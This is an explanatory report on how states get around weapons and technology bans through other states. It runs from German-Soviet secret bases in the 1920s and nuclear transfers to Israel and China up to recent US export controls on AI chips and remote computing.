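# Proxy and offshore proliferation: how states supply banned technology to other states, and what this means for controlling advanced computing

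## What proxy and offshore proliferation means

Proliferation is the spread of weapons, or of the technology behind them, to states that did not have them before. In proxy and offshore proliferation, a state gets around a ban by relying on another state's help, indifference or territory. The second state may house the forbidden work, hand over designs and equipment, resell what it received from others, or serve as a stop on a shipping route. In the 1920s, for example, German pilots trained in the Soviet Union because a peace treaty denied Germany an air force. The technology at issue now includes the processors that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI). The United States has restricted their sale to China since October 2022, and has since had to deal with chips and computing power reaching Chinese companies through other countries.

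### Five routes around a ban

The German case is an example of hosting. In *Sowing the Wind*, published by War on the Rocks, the historian Ian Johnson describes the secret bases that the German and Soviet militaries set up from 1925: two for chemical weapons, one for armoured warfare and a flying school at Lipetsk. German officers and engineers did the work themselves, out of reach of the Allied inspectors in Germany.

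A government can also hand over the capability itself, which is direct supply. North Korea did this when it exported goods for a reactor at al-Kibar in Syria between 2001 and 2007. *Outlawing State-Sponsored Nuclear-Procurement Programs and Pursuing Recovery of Misappropriated Nuclear Goods* (Spector, 2016) counts this case as deliberate promotion by the exporting state.

In onward supply, a state that was once a customer becomes a supplier. North Korea based its Nodong missile on Soviet Scud technology. *Proliferation Rings* (Braun and Chyba, 2004) cites anonymous officials who said that North Korea gave Pakistan the missile's plans from as early as 1993. In return, Pakistan's Khan Research Laboratory reportedly began in 1998 to give North Korea blueprints and parts for gas centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium.

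Goods can also reach a forbidden buyer through a transit country, which neither makes them nor is their final destination. US prosecutors charged a Taiwanese father and son over advanced machine tools that the son's firm in Illinois had exported to Taiwan in 2009 and 2010. Analysts believe the father then sent the tools on to North Korea. Nothing in the case suggests that Taiwan's government took part.

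The newest route is remote use, in which no goods need to reach the recipient. A company in China rents time on chips in a data centre in a third country, sends its programs and data over the network, and gets the results back. In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs controls on civilian goods with military uses, issued a rule against this. The agency said the rule was meant to stop companies from evading existing restrictions "through remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries" (BIS, 2026).

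### The parties, and how far a government is involved

Every such transfer has a recipient state, which wants a capability that some rule denies it, and a controlling state or group of states, which made the rule and tries to enforce it. A sponsor state knowingly supplies the capability or shelters its development. A host state has the recipient's work or equipment on its territory, and goods pass through a transit country on their way to the recipient. One government can fill several of these roles, as the Soviet Union did when it was both host and sponsor to Germany. A country in which a Chinese firm rents chips is also a host, but its government may not know about the contract.

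What the exporting government knew and wanted matters more for policy than the route the goods took. Spector describes three groups of states from which nuclear goods reached Iran, North Korea and others after 2000. Some governments deliberately promoted the exports, as North Korea did with Syria. Others were willing to ignore them, which Spector suggests may explain many exports from China to Iran and North Korea. The rest, including the United States, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the countries of western Europe, were victims whose export laws the buyers repeatedly broke.

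From outside, the second and third of these can look identical. American officials told Spector that China in effect presents itself as a victim whose economy is too large for it to stop every sensitive shipment. That may be partly true, but counting shipments cannot settle it. Spector's list of transit points for Iranian and North Korean purchases includes Bahrain, the United Arab Emirates, Malaysia, Singapore and Vietnam, with China and Turkey listed as both sources and transit points. The list shows where goods went but not what any ministry knew. How a government responds when given names and dates is better evidence.

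Even sponsorship can be hard to establish. Pakistani officials denied the centrifuge trade until April 2004, when they released parts of a confession by Abdul Qadeer Khan, a key figure in the country's nuclear programme. The trade counts as state-sponsored if the army or the cabinet approved it, and as the work of a rogue laboratory if Khan acted alone.

The remedy depends on the government's role. A government whose territory smugglers use will often welcome intelligence, training and customs equipment. One that ignores the smuggling needs an incentive to enforce controls, which more customs equipment will not provide. A sponsor has already accepted the risk of exposure, so the controlling state has to either change the sponsor's view of whether the transfers are worth that risk or prevent it from getting the goods.

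Spector's phrase "state-sponsored procurement" can mislead because the sponsor in it is the buyer's government, which runs a purchasing network abroad. In this report, a sponsor is always on the supplying side.

### What makes a capability banned

Bans on technology come from treaties, the UN Security Council, groups of supplier countries and national laws, and each source binds a different set of governments.

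In 1919 the victors of the First World War imposed the Treaty of Versailles on Germany. Article 171, in the Office of the Historian's *Chapter II.—Armament, munitions and material (Art. 164 to 172)*, prohibited Germany from making or importing tanks and poison gas. Article 170 banned the import of arms of every kind. Both articles applied to German territory, and a tank on a Soviet testing ground had been neither made in Germany nor imported into it. The treaty did restrict some work abroad. Article 179, in the Nuremberg Trials Project's *Part V. Military, Naval and Air Clauses* (1919), forbade Germany to send military missions to any foreign country and obliged it to stop its citizens from leaving to train foreign forces. In return, the Allies promised, "so far as they are concerned", not to employ Germans as military instructors. Soviet Russia was not a party to the treaty, so on a plain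 reading only the German government broke its obligations at Lipetsk.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 binds only states that join it, and a member may leave on three months' notice. It defines nuclear-weapon states as those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, the text kept by the UN's disarmament office, sets out the main non-proliferation obligations in three articles. Article I forbids nuclear-weapon states to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, or to help any non-nuclear-weapon state make or acquire them. Article II forbids the other members to receive or make such weapons or to seek help in making them. Article III requires those members to accept safeguards, which are inspections and accounting by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to check that nuclear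 material stays in peaceful use. It also forbids every member to export nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state for peaceful purposes unless safeguards will apply.

Versailles applied mostly within Germany's territory, but Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty covers a state's peaceful nuclear activities on its own soil and those "carried out under its control anywhere". On paper, that includes a plant the state controls in a host country. The treaty's duties on suppliers have a wider gap. Article I's ban on assistance applies only to the nuclear-weapon states, and states outside the treaty have no duties under it. Pakistan never joined, and North Korea was a member until it announced its withdrawal in 2003. If the centrifuges Pakistan supplied to North Korea in 1998 were meant for a bomb, North Korea violated Article II by seeking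 them, but Pakistan did not violate the treaty by supplying them.

Security Council resolutions can fill such a gap, because the Council can bind every UN member whatever treaties it has signed. Resolution 1540 of 2004 requires all states to adopt export controls on materials for weapons of mass destruction. Other resolutions restrict exports to particular countries. Since 2006 the Council has prohibited exports to North Korea of nuclear-related goods that also have civilian uses. It placed the same embargo on Iran in 2008, and in 2015 replaced it with case-by-case approval as part of a nuclear agreement. Spector points out that the Council never punished either country for the smuggling itself. It sanctioned Iran for failing to comply with safeguards and North Korea for its nuclear and missile tests, in both cases years after the illicit buying had begun.

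Supplier groups are looser. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which had 48 member governments when Spector wrote, agrees on guidelines and lists of goods, which each member then puts into its own law. The members can also agree to make exceptions. Their guidelines reserve specialised nuclear exports for countries with safeguards on all their nuclear activities. *Would the U.S. Sanction Allies Seeking the Bomb?* (Highsmith, 2023) notes that only India has an exception, which it obtained after heavy American lobbying.

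A supplier group can do little about trade between countries outside it. In December 2002, a Spanish warship stopped a ship called the So San about 600 miles off Yemen, and the boarding party found 15 North Korean Scud missiles under bags of cement (Los Angeles Times, 2002). Neither North Korea nor Yemen belonged to the Missile Technology Control Regime, the suppliers' arrangement that restricts exports of such missiles. The Spanish and American governments knew who had sent the missiles and where they were going, but had no law that the delivery broke, and the United States let the cargo go. In a statement reproduced by SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, a US spokesman conceded that there was authority to stop and search the ship but "no clear authority to seize the shipment".

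### National controls and how far they reach

Most day-to-day enforcement happens through national export controls. Licensing officers spend much of their time on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. These goods are an old problem in the nuclear field, because power generation and weapons share technologies. *Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, from the National Academies, explains that a plant that enriches uranium for reactors can generally be altered to enrich it for bombs. Ordinary industrial goods such as pumps, valves, carbon fibre and high-strength aluminium can also be dual-use. According to Spector, Iran and North Korea turned to such goods because the members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group had been fairly successful at keeping specialised nuclear equipment from reaching them.

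For those goods, export rules have to take into account who will use them. An end-use control requires a licence because of what the buyer intends to do with an item, even if the item would otherwise not need one. It usually applies when the exporter knows, or has reason to know, of the forbidden purpose. Re-export controls apply after the first sale, when someone ships an item from one foreign country to another. Both kinds of control are meant to prevent diversion, the offence of moving a lawfully exported item to a user or a use that the rules forbid.

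A purchase can break these laws without breaking a treaty. A photograph from President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad's tour of the Natanz enrichment plant in Iran shows an American-made pressure transducer, one of more than a thousand at the site that Iran had acquired in violation of export law. Natanz was under IAEA safeguards, but the inspectors found no diversion of nuclear material and had no mandate to object to the origin of the instruments. Iran could therefore expand the plant with smuggled parts without violating the agency's rules.

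Conversely, a transfer that the NPT allows can still bring penalties under American law, so whether it is "illicit" depends on which rules one applies. Under the NPT, a state may buy enrichment equipment for peaceful use if it accepts safeguards. Highsmith explains that American law nonetheless cuts off economic and military aid to a country that receives such equipment from any supplier, unless the president grants a waiver.

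The restrictions on AI chips are almost entirely American. No treaty or Security Council resolution forbids China to own or use them, and China could veto any such resolution. The United States relies on its position in the supply chain. Its foreign direct product rule extends its export controls to goods that factories abroad make with American technology, and its re-export and end-use controls still apply when a chip changes owner. The November 2026 rule, analysed in the law firm Morrison Foerster's client briefing *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), covers data centres anywhere in the world that provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters in China or in other countries under a US arms embargo. Operators already serving such customers must obtain a licence within 90 days or "face future export restrictions".

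That threat works on a company that needs next year's chips, but it creates no duty for the government of the country where the data centre stands. That government may help, stay neutral or object without breaking any international obligation, unless it has separately made a commitment. Other governments also have leverage. In January 2025 the United States issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide, tiered licensing scheme for advanced chips. Partners, allies and the industry protested, and in May the United States announced that it would not enforce the scheme. Calling a government a sponsor in a chip case therefore describes its stance towards an American ban. Calling a government a sponsor of North Korea's nuclear programme is a more serious accusation, because the Security Council has forbidden all states from giving such help.

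### Neighbouring terms, and weapons stationed abroad

The phrase "offshore proliferation" has no settled definition. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Foreseeable, Foreseen, Ignored* (2016) uses "offshoring", without defining the word, for the suspicion that Iran had moved nuclear weapons work to North Korea. The article says that open sources cannot establish how far the collaboration went, so it is better evidence of how people use the word than of what Iran did. *Nuclear Outsourcing to Pyongyang?* (Landau and Levkowitz, 2016) calls the same idea "outsourcing". In security studies, "proxy" usually means an armed group or hackers acting for a state, but here the intermediary is itself a state.

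Scholars have defined some narrower terms. Braun and Chyba call supply from members of the formal nuclear exporters' groups first-tier proliferation. In second-tier proliferation, developing countries outside those groups trade among themselves. Braun and Chyba worried that these "proliferation rings" would eventually need nothing from the established suppliers, leaving export controls with little to restrict. The political scientist Matthew Kroenig's "sensitive nuclear assistance" covers only state help with bomb design, weapons-grade material, or enrichment and reprocessing plants. In *Seeking the Bomb*, Vipin Narang uses "sheltered pursuit" for cases in which a major power protects a weaker state for a time while it works on a bomb. NDU Press (2024) lists Israel, North Korea and Pakistan as the three states that took this path. The protector need not supply anything, and may simply have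 more urgent concerns. A review of the book by the Arms Control Association gives the example of American priorities after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Sheltered pursuit therefore partly overlaps with both sponsoring and tolerating.

Stationing weapons in another country differs from proxy and offshore proliferation because the owner keeps control of them. The United States, for example, keeps nuclear bombs under its own control at air bases in several European NATO countries. Article I of the NPT forbids the transfer of nuclear weapons or of "control over such weapons". It can be read as allowing this arrangement, since a government that stores its own bombs on an ally's soil, and alone can release them, has transferred neither. If it takes the bombs home, the ally is left without a weapon or the means of making one. By contrast, the German officers who trained at Lipetsk returned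 with skills that inspectors could not take away.

Remote use of chips resembles stationing in that the recipient never takes possession of the hardware. But the recipient decides what the chips compute and keeps the trained model when the lease ends.

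## Doing banned work on another state's territory

The military partnership between Germany and the Soviet Union from 1922 to 1933 is the best-documented case of hosting. The Treaty of Versailles banned Germany from having military aircraft, tanks and poison gas, and limited its army to 100,000 men. An Inter-Allied Control Commission sent inspectors into Germany to oversee the destruction of weapons and the conversion of arms factories. General Hans von Seeckt, who commanded the army from 1920 to 1926, could do little about its size, but he could try to keep up with the technology. Helm Speidel, who worked on the secret air programme in Berlin and Russia from 1927, recalled in *Reichswehr und Rote Armee* (1953) that the army was afraid of becoming a backward police force that had lost touch with modern war. He wrote from memory because the army had routinely destroyed most of the papers,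 so his figures are a participant's estimates.

### Rapallo, the front companies and the Junkers plant

The Russian Civil War had wrecked the Soviet arms industry, and Leon Trotsky, who headed the Red Army, wanted German capital and engineers to rebuild it. The Soviet and German militaries also wanted to destroy Poland, which had gained land from the former German and Russian empires. Secret talks began in Berlin in September 1921.

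On 16 April 1922 Germany and Soviet Russia signed the Treaty of Rapallo. They dropped their claims against each other for debts and damages, restored diplomatic relations and agreed on favourable trade terms. Popular histories often say the treaty had a secret military annex, which HistoryNet dates to two months later. The editor who introduced Speidel's memoir concluded that there was neither an annex nor a formal military convention. The two armies did reach agreements, which they extended every year, but they kept these separate from the treaty, so foreign diplomats could not learn about the military work from its text.

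Seeckt at first wanted to move arms production to Soviet Russia so that Germany would have factories out of Allied reach in a future war. According to Johnson's *The Road to Worldwide Conflagration*, the army opened a secret office in 1921 to find German firms willing to go there, and in March 1922 it began investing directly in some of their projects. The firms leased and ran Soviet plants and shared the profits with the Soviet state. Two of the main projects were a Junkers aircraft works at Fili, outside Moscow, and Bersol, a group of poison gas laboratories and factories near Samara.

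A front company called GEFU, with offices in Berlin and Moscow, handled German help for the Soviet arms industry. It also arranged deliveries of Soviet-made artillery shells, which the German army could not get at home. In 1925 another front company, WIKO, replaced it.

Most of the factories did badly in a country still impoverished by civil war. Johnson wrote in War on the Rocks that the Junkers plant at Fili became one of the most productive aircraft plants in the Soviet Union, but it disappointed both sides and Junkers lost a lot of money. Training and testing were easier to move abroad than mass production, because they needed an airfield and a few hundred people rather than a working industrial economy.

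### The flying school at Lipetsk

Speidel says German building at Lipetsk, a spa town south-east of Moscow, began in 1924. Johnson dates the lease of the airfield to 1925. Flying courses also began that year, so the two dates probably mark different stages of the same project.

Germany could teach future military pilots the basics at civilian flying schools and test aircraft at its own airfields. It used Lipetsk for air combat training and for testing the aircraft's guns and bombs, because the military purpose of that work would have been impossible to hide at home.

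The German army paid for the school. Officials took a secret "blue budget" out of the defence budget before parliament saw it, and about 10 million marks a year of this went to the air inspectorate. The inspectorate spent roughly 5 million on training and other preparations inside Germany and 3 million on technical work in both countries, which left 2 million for Lipetsk. Special funds covered the original construction. The army also bought about 100 Dutch Fokker fighters with money left over from a fund for passive resistance in the Ruhr in 1923.

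About 60 Germans lived at Lipetsk year-round. In summer some 50 trainees and a test team of 70 to 100 joined them, and after 1930 the summer total rose from around 200 to around 300. Speidel counts about 120 fighter pilots who trained there between 1925 and 1933. Between 1928 and 1930 the school also trained about 100 observers, the officers who handled navigation, photography and artillery spotting from the air. Johnson's total of nearly 1,000 Germans includes mechanics and engineers.

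From 1928 the school ran larger-scale technical trials, in which specialists from the army's weapons office and from private firms tested bombs, guns and sights on new aircraft. After the 1931 trials the army adopted six types of fighter and reconnaissance aircraft as its standard models. It prepared the technical groundwork for industry to mass-produce them when needed, but held off production because the aircraft would have gone out of date in storage.

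### The tank school and the gas test site

The tank school, Kama, was near Kazan on the Volga. Johnson places its opening in 1927, and Speidel around 1930. Klaus Müller, a German who lived at the school, wrote a memoir covering 1929 to 1933, which is consistent with the two armies founding the site in 1927 and starting to teach there in 1929. More than 200 Soviet and German students learned to drive, command and maintain tanks there. Engineers from Krupp, Rheinmetall and Daimler brought prototypes, which the German army had disguised on paper as tractors. The army's motor transport inspectorate paid for the German side from its share of the blue budget.

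Dates for the gas programme vary even more. According to Johnson, the two militaries signed a contract in August 1926 and started work at Podosinki, on the edge of Moscow, where German chemists posed as employees of an agricultural company and tested ways of spraying gas from aircraft. Some test runs were so inaccurate that the site's closeness to Moscow became a problem, and the partners moved to a larger site in the Saratov region, code-named Tomka. CISSM's *A History of Soviet and Russian Chemical Weapons* (2019) dates the collaboration to 1926–1933, while Speidel dates the opening of the Saratov site to 1927 or 1928. A German Federal Archive caption on Wikimedia Commons' *Gasübungsplatz "Tomka", Deutsches Personal* gives 1928 to 1931. The starting dates may differ because some writers count from Podosinki and others from Tomka. The 1931 end date is harder to explain, though the archive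 warns that its original captions may contain errors.

Speidel, an airman, says the artillery inspectorate ran and financed Tomka, but he gives no headcount for it. One of its main results was that German commanders, according to Johnson, became convinced that gas did not suit the fast-moving warfare they were planning.

### What each side gained

Germany gained a place to practise, and the Soviet Union mostly received knowledge in return. German instructors trained Soviet ground crews at Lipetsk, and Soviet pilots flew the German prototypes. In Germany, 156 senior Soviet officers attended manoeuvres and courses.

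Speidel thought the exchange was lopsided. The Germans handed over their manuals, tactical studies and even their plans for secret rearmament, while Soviet officers postponed or cancelled most of what they had promised in return. The one time they put on a large display of aircraft, most of the aircraft were obsolete.

His complaint holds better for aviation than for tanks. A Soviet report on Kama lists features that Soviet designers took from German tanks, including a Krupp suspension for the T-28, but the Germans also copied the T-28's three-man turret. The Soviet Union gained a lot in chemical weapons, where German scientists introduced better production processes. NTI's *Russia Chemical Overview* judges that by the 1930s the Soviet programme no longer lagged behind those of other industrial powers. Factories mattered more than any single design. Johnson calculates that just before the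 Second World War, most Soviet production of tanks and chemical weapons depended on plants that German firms had built, managed or equipped between 1921 and 1933.

### What the inspectors could not see

The Control Commission had authority only in Germany. Its inspectors could visit a factory in Essen but not a firing range at Kazan, and the Soviet Union had no duty to let them in because it had never signed the treaty.

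They could still have found some traces. Officers disappeared from the army list before they left for Russia, money left the defence budget, and ships sailed between Stettin and Leningrad. The shipments broke the treaty regardless of what happened in Russia, because Article 170 covered exports of arms as well as imports. When a member of parliament asked the British government in June 1922 about German arms going to Russia, the minister answered that there had been many reports but "no definite proofs" (Hansard, *HC Deb 13 June 1922 vol 155 c207W*, 1922). Speidel recalls that the Germans sent British-made aircraft engines from Russia back to the manufacturer in England for repair, and collected them afterwards without anyone noticing the connection.

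### The exposure of 1926

The secret came out after Junkers made losses at its Fili factory and its owner leaked details to members of the Reichstag, the German parliament. On 3 December 1926 the *Manchester Guardian* published a report by its Berlin correspondent, Frederick Voigt. Far Outliers' *Russo-German Rearmament, 1926* (2024), an excerpt from Frank McDonough's history of the Weimar Republic, describes Voigt's findings, including the agreement between Junkers and the Soviet government to build military aircraft.

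On 16 December the Social Democrat Philipp Scheidemann, a former head of government, told the Reichstag that officers had travelled to Russia on false passports, and he named the ships that had brought shells from Leningrad. Papers Past's *Crisis in Reichstag*, a press report from the time, counts four ships, and the editor of Speidel's memoir counts three. A Communist deputy dismissed the story as a fairy tale. The story embarrassed his party because it meant that the Soviet Union was arming the troops who had put down Communist risings in Germany. The government lost a vote of no confidence the next day and resigned.

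Johnson treats the Russian revelations as the cause of the government's fall, but contemporaries gave more weight to domestic politics. The Auckland Star's *German Political Crisis* (1926) attributed the vote to anger at the defence minister, Otto Gessler, for failing to resist nationalist attempts to control the army. The editor of Speidel's memoir likewise noted that Scheidemann spent much of his speech on the army's links to right-wing groups and, apart from the shells, was vague about military work abroad. The bases' existence therefore remained largely secret.

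In February 1927 Gessler told a closed committee that the army had received munitions and aircraft from the Soviet Union. *Importations from Russia*, another press report, from the National Library of New Zealand, quotes him as saying, "All these transactions with the Soviet are ended." But Lipetsk expanded greatly that year, and Gessler very probably knew that he was misleading the committee. Historians disagree about how many politicians knew about the secret work. Johnson writes that the government was largely unaware of it. The editor of Speidel's memoir was certain that every chancellor, defence minister and foreign minister before 1933 knew, and cited interviews with former generals. Both accounts could be true if a few ministers knew and the rest of the cabinet did not.

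The Allies did nothing in response to the scandal. Their inspectors left Germany within weeks, in January 1927, at Britain's request. The commission's final report said that Germany "has never disarmed, has never had the intention of disarming". Access to Lipetsk would have given the inspectors better evidence, but they had reached the right conclusion without it. Britain had come to see Germany as a possible partner, while France still saw it as a future enemy but could not act alone. After a short pause, Joseph Stalin and the German foreign minister, Gustav Stresemann, approved more cooperation. Exposure had delayed the two armies somewhat and brought down a German cabinet, but nobody had penalized either state for continuing.

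### How much the bases contributed to rearmament

Johnson's strongest claim is that Adolf Hitler could not have launched his wars without the technical results of this work. In an interview with the Nanovic Institute, he said more moderately that the partnership "provided the basis for rapid German rearmament". When Hitler took power in January 1933, the army already had trained officers, tested prototypes and up-to-date doctrine. Speidel agrees about the air force. He estimates that about 450 flying personnel were available at that point, and says that military pilot training would have been impossible without Lipetsk.

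In *The Wages of Destruction*, the economic historian Adam Tooze offers a different explanation, emphasising the Nazi regime's willingness to spend. In June 1933 the regime settled on a military programme of 35 billion marks over eight years. Lipetsk had cost about 20 million marks in ten years, excluding construction and the first aircraft. In War on the Rocks, Johnson also presents the German-Soviet pact of 1939 as the culmination of two decades of effort by both sides, but the editor of Speidel's memoir denied that the work of the 1920s led directly to it.

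Speidel's numbers support a narrower version of Johnson's argument. Only about 220 of those 450 airmen had trained at Lipetsk. The others had trained in Germany, though with methods the army had worked out in Russia. The aircraft tested in 1931 gave the new air force planes it could fly immediately, but a later generation replaced most of them before the war. The Messerschmitt 109, Germany's main fighter in 1939, first flew in 1935. Johnson's argument is stronger for tanks, since he traces the main German models of the early war years to engineering work at Kazan.

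The bases probably saved Germany several years, mainly by giving it instructors and experienced designers, who take longer to train than machines take to build. That head start was valuable because Britain and France were slow to respond. The size of the German forces in 1939 depended on money, factories and conscription at home rather than on this head start. It is fair to say that the bases made the speed of the first two or three years of rearmament possible, but saying they made the war as a whole possible would overstate their effect.

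### Dutch submarines and an Argentine missile

The German navy used a quieter arrangement for submarines, which Versailles also prohibited. In 1922, with the navy's backing, three German shipyards founded the Ingenieurskantoor voor Scheepsbouw (IvS) in The Hague, a Dutch company that designed submarines for foreign governments. Yards in the Netherlands and Finland built boats to its plans for the Turkish and Finnish navies, and German engineers and naval officers took part in the trials. The German navy also backed two prototypes that had no foreign buyer at first. A yard in Spain built one, which later went to Turkey, and a yard in Finland built the other, the small *Vesikko*, which the Finnish navy later bought. The *Vesikko* was the model for Germany's Type II submarines. The first, *U-1*, entered service on 29 June 1935, eleven days after Britain agreed to let Germany have submarines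 again.

The Dutch government was not a partner in the way the Soviet government was. It had been neutral in the war and was not a party to Versailles, and the company on its territory was legally registered and had lawful customers. The office could sell openly to foreign navies, so it needed no secret base, and even the prototypes eventually found buyers. Inspectors would have found no submarine in Germany and only drawings in The Hague. Two years after the Junkers affair, another scandal revealed that Germany was having submarines built, and the Allies again took no action.

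Condor II was a 1980s project, spread over several countries, to develop a ballistic missile with a range of about 1,000 kilometres. The Argentine air force led development at a plant near Córdoba, Egypt joined in the mid-1980s, and Iraq supplied much of the money. A group of European companies centred on the Swiss firm Consen provided engineers and equipment. No treaty banned such missiles, but the seven governments that founded the Missile Technology Control Regime in 1987 would not sell one to Iraq, so Iraq helped pay for others to develop one.

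This time the controlling states did act against the host states. In 1988 American agents arrested an Egyptian-born rocket engineer in California for trying to send missile materials to Egypt, and Egypt withdrew from the project under American pressure. Argentina's new president, Carlos Menem, wanted closer relations with Washington and cancelled the project in the early 1990s, and the Córdoba plant passed to a civilian space agency. Iraq had meanwhile built its own facilities for the missile's motors, but UN inspectors destroyed much of the equipment after the Gulf War of 1991, and Condor II never entered service.

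Unlike the Soviet Union in the 1920s, Argentina and Egypt had much to gain from good relations with the state that objected. Iraq also still needed Western parts and engineers, so customs officers could interrupt its supplies, whereas Germany itself had supplied nearly everything at Lipetsk except stone and timber.

### What hosting requires

A recipient needs foreign territory only while its own is closely watched. After the Allied inspectors left in 1927, Germany could do more at home, and when the observer courses at Lipetsk ended in 1930, the army moved that training to Brunswick. This alarmed the Soviets, who asked for the courses back and proposed that Germany also train night bomber units in Russia. Germany depended less on its host once inspections at home had ended, but the banned work continued.

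The request also shows how much the host wanted from the arrangement. Soviet officers had shown little interest in the observer courses while they lasted, but the move suggested that Germany might soon need no Soviet bases. The Red Air Force would then be unable to observe German technology. A controlling state that cannot inspect the host can try to offer it something better, as the United States did with Argentina. Britain and France had nothing comparable to offer Moscow in the 1920s, and they do not seem to have looked for anything.

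The recipient must also be able to bring home what it has learned or made, and the host may have some control over that. In 1933 Hitler ordered the army to end the partnership, and Speidel travelled to Lipetsk to close the school. Both sides wanted the newest test aircraft, and the Soviet authorities controlled the railways and the airspace. The talks stalled until a Soviet air force general in Moscow agreed that the Germans could take the aircraft and all their movable equipment. In return the Red Air Force kept the buildings and about 50 worn-out Fokkers. Korrell (2007), in *Albatros- und Heinkel-Flugzeuge bei der Fliegerschule der Reichswehr in Lipezk*, dates the German withdrawal to 12 October. The Germans needed trains, ships and Soviet permission to take their machines home, while the pilots took their skills with them. A state that trains a model in an overseas data centre can send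 it home over the network.

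## Direct supply between governments

In direct supply, the sponsor sends plants, materials, designs or instructors to a recipient that works in its own country, whereas the German officers at Lipetsk did their banned work abroad. Three nuclear cases have large public records: French help to Israel from 1956, Soviet help to China until 1960, and Chinese help to Pakistan in the 1980s.

None of these transfers broke the NPT, because the first two came before it and neither China nor Pakistan was a member in the 1980s. The United States opposed the spread of nuclear weapons throughout, but it had no legal power over the three suppliers. Most of the legal limits came from promises that a recipient made to a supplier, such as a promise to use a reactor only for peaceful purposes.

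A nuclear bomb needs either highly enriched uranium, which comes from an enrichment plant, or plutonium. Plutonium forms in a reactor's fuel, and a reprocessing plant then separates it out. A country that buys both a reactor and a reprocessing plant therefore has a route to a bomb.

The governments kept all three transfers secret, so the evidence is uneven. Declassified papers from the time are the most reliable. Participants' recollections are the next most reliable, but people forget and have reputations to protect. Intelligence reports are hard to rate when censors have removed the sources. Most of what historians write about motives is inference.

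### France and Israel

France and Israel publicly admitted only to scientific cooperation, and officials on both sides told the news agency JTA that it had no military purpose. The two countries secretly concluded an agreement in the autumn of 1957. According to the Center for Israel Education, its official version was about generating power, and the weapons purpose was not officially recorded. Shimon Peres, the senior official in Israel's defence ministry, assured the French foreign minister, Christian Pineau, that the reactor was peaceful. *France's government was collapsing, but Peres would not take 'non'*, in The Times of Israel, recounts that he also said Israel would consult France before changing the reactor's use.

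During the negotiations, the package grew from a small research reactor in September 1956 to a large plutonium-producing one a year later, near Dimona in the Negev desert (Cohen and Burr, 2015, *The U.S. Discovery of Israel's Secret Nuclear Project*). It also came to include an underground reprocessing plant, which few people on either side knew about (Cohen and Burr, 2025, *How Israel Deceived the U.S. and Built the Bomb*).

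Declassified American files document the reactor well. The evidence for France's part in the reprocessing plant is mainly testimony, but it comes from people in a position to know. In *Interview with Bertrand Goldschmidt by Avner Cohen* (1993), Goldschmidt, who had handled foreign relations for the French atomic energy commission, confirmed that France agreed to supply the plant. He recalled that the commission took a large cash payment for its know-how, on top of what French companies earned. French officials first publicly acknowledged the plant in 1986, according to the Jewish Virtual Library.

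André Finkelstein, who worked with Goldschmidt, described several French motives in *Interview with André Finkelstein by Avner Cohen* (1993). Many politicians sympathised with Israel, and the war in Algeria had turned France against the Arab states. The failed attack on Egypt by France, Britain and Israel in 1956 probably left the prime minister, Guy Mollet, feeling indebted to Israel. France also wanted money. Finkelstein remembered the price as "terribly high" and said that Israel had to buy two dilapidated French ships as part of the payment. He never saw the contract, which was still classified when he spoke.

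The French government was divided. Francis Perrin, the commission's scientific head, was happy to help Israel with a reactor but resisted the plutonium plant for some time. Goldschmidt remembered Pineau as entirely in favour, while The Times of Israel reports that he was the main opponent because he feared American sanctions. Both accounts may be right if Pineau liked the idea but worried about the consequences.

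Israel still had a lot to do. France had not yet built a bomb in 1956, and Goldschmidt said it could not have taught Israel how to make one. The reactor also needed heavy water, which lets a reactor run on unenriched uranium. Israel bought 20 tons from Norway in 1959 and promised to use it peacefully. Norway obtained the right to inspect the heavy water but did so only once, in 1961, before the reactor was running.

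Israel also had to hide the reprocessing plant from American visitors, who inspected Dimona eight times between 1961 and 1969. An American intelligence committee had concluded in December 1960 that the project included one. But Burr and Cohen (2024), in *1960 Intelligence Report Said Israeli Nuclear Site Was for Weapons*, found that American officials left the question open in every later assessment they know of until the late 1960s. According to Cohen and Burr, Israel finished the plant by 1965, began producing plutonium in 1966 and assembled its first devices just before the war of June 1967. The claim about the devices rests largely on a participant's testimony, published in 2017 after his death.

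France ended its supply slowly. In 1960 President Charles de Gaulle ordered work on the reprocessing plant to stop, but agreed to finish the reactor. That November a member of France's atomic energy commission told American officials that France was not helping Israel build a nuclear power reactor. The National Security Archive's *Dimona Revealed* notes that this was literally true, since Dimona was not a power reactor, but was meant to mislead. In December de Gaulle's foreign minister, Maurice Couve de Murville, admitted that France had helped with the reactor. He said that any plutonium would go to France, but Israel never sent the used fuel back.

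De Gaulle's order had less effect than he may have intended. Finkelstein told Cohen what he had heard from the head of the French company on the project. The French government ordered the company to dismiss its staff, and the Israelis set up another company the same day and rehired them, keeping the engineers they needed. This account is second-hand, but it fits with others that French firms kept working after the government withdrew. Finkelstein suspected that de Gaulle knew. If so, France had gone from sponsoring the transfer to tolerating it.

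### The Soviet Union and China

Soviet nuclear help to China began openly. In January 1955 the Soviet government announced that it would help China and several eastern European countries with peaceful atomic research. In an agreement that April, it promised China a research reactor and a cyclotron, a type of particle accelerator. From 1956 Chinese physicists worked at an international institute in Dubna, near Moscow. Shen and Xia (2012), in *Between Aid and Restriction*, draw on Chinese and Russian archives, memoirs and interviews to show that Mao Zedong wanted to use this civil help as the basis for a bomb. The Chinese leadership had approved a weapons programme two days before the Soviet announcement.

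In a secret military agreement of 15 October 1957, the Soviet Union promised China a teaching model of an atomic bomb with blueprints, equipment for a uranium enrichment plant, uranium to feed it, and missiles. It delivered some of this, including R-2 missiles sent by train. The R-2 was an improved version of the German V-2, and the Soviet army had already retired it. Soviet specialists designed plants, installed equipment and lectured on the bomb. A Chinese official remembered more than 1,000 of them in the nuclear ministry, while the figure in Russian sources is 640.

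The Soviet government limited what its specialists could teach the Chinese. Weapons lecturers had to keep to a 1951 design, and missile instructors to equipment China had already received. The government also withheld important enrichment technology and never sent the model bomb. Shen and Xia therefore say that Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, exaggerated when he later claimed that his government had kept no secrets from the Chinese.

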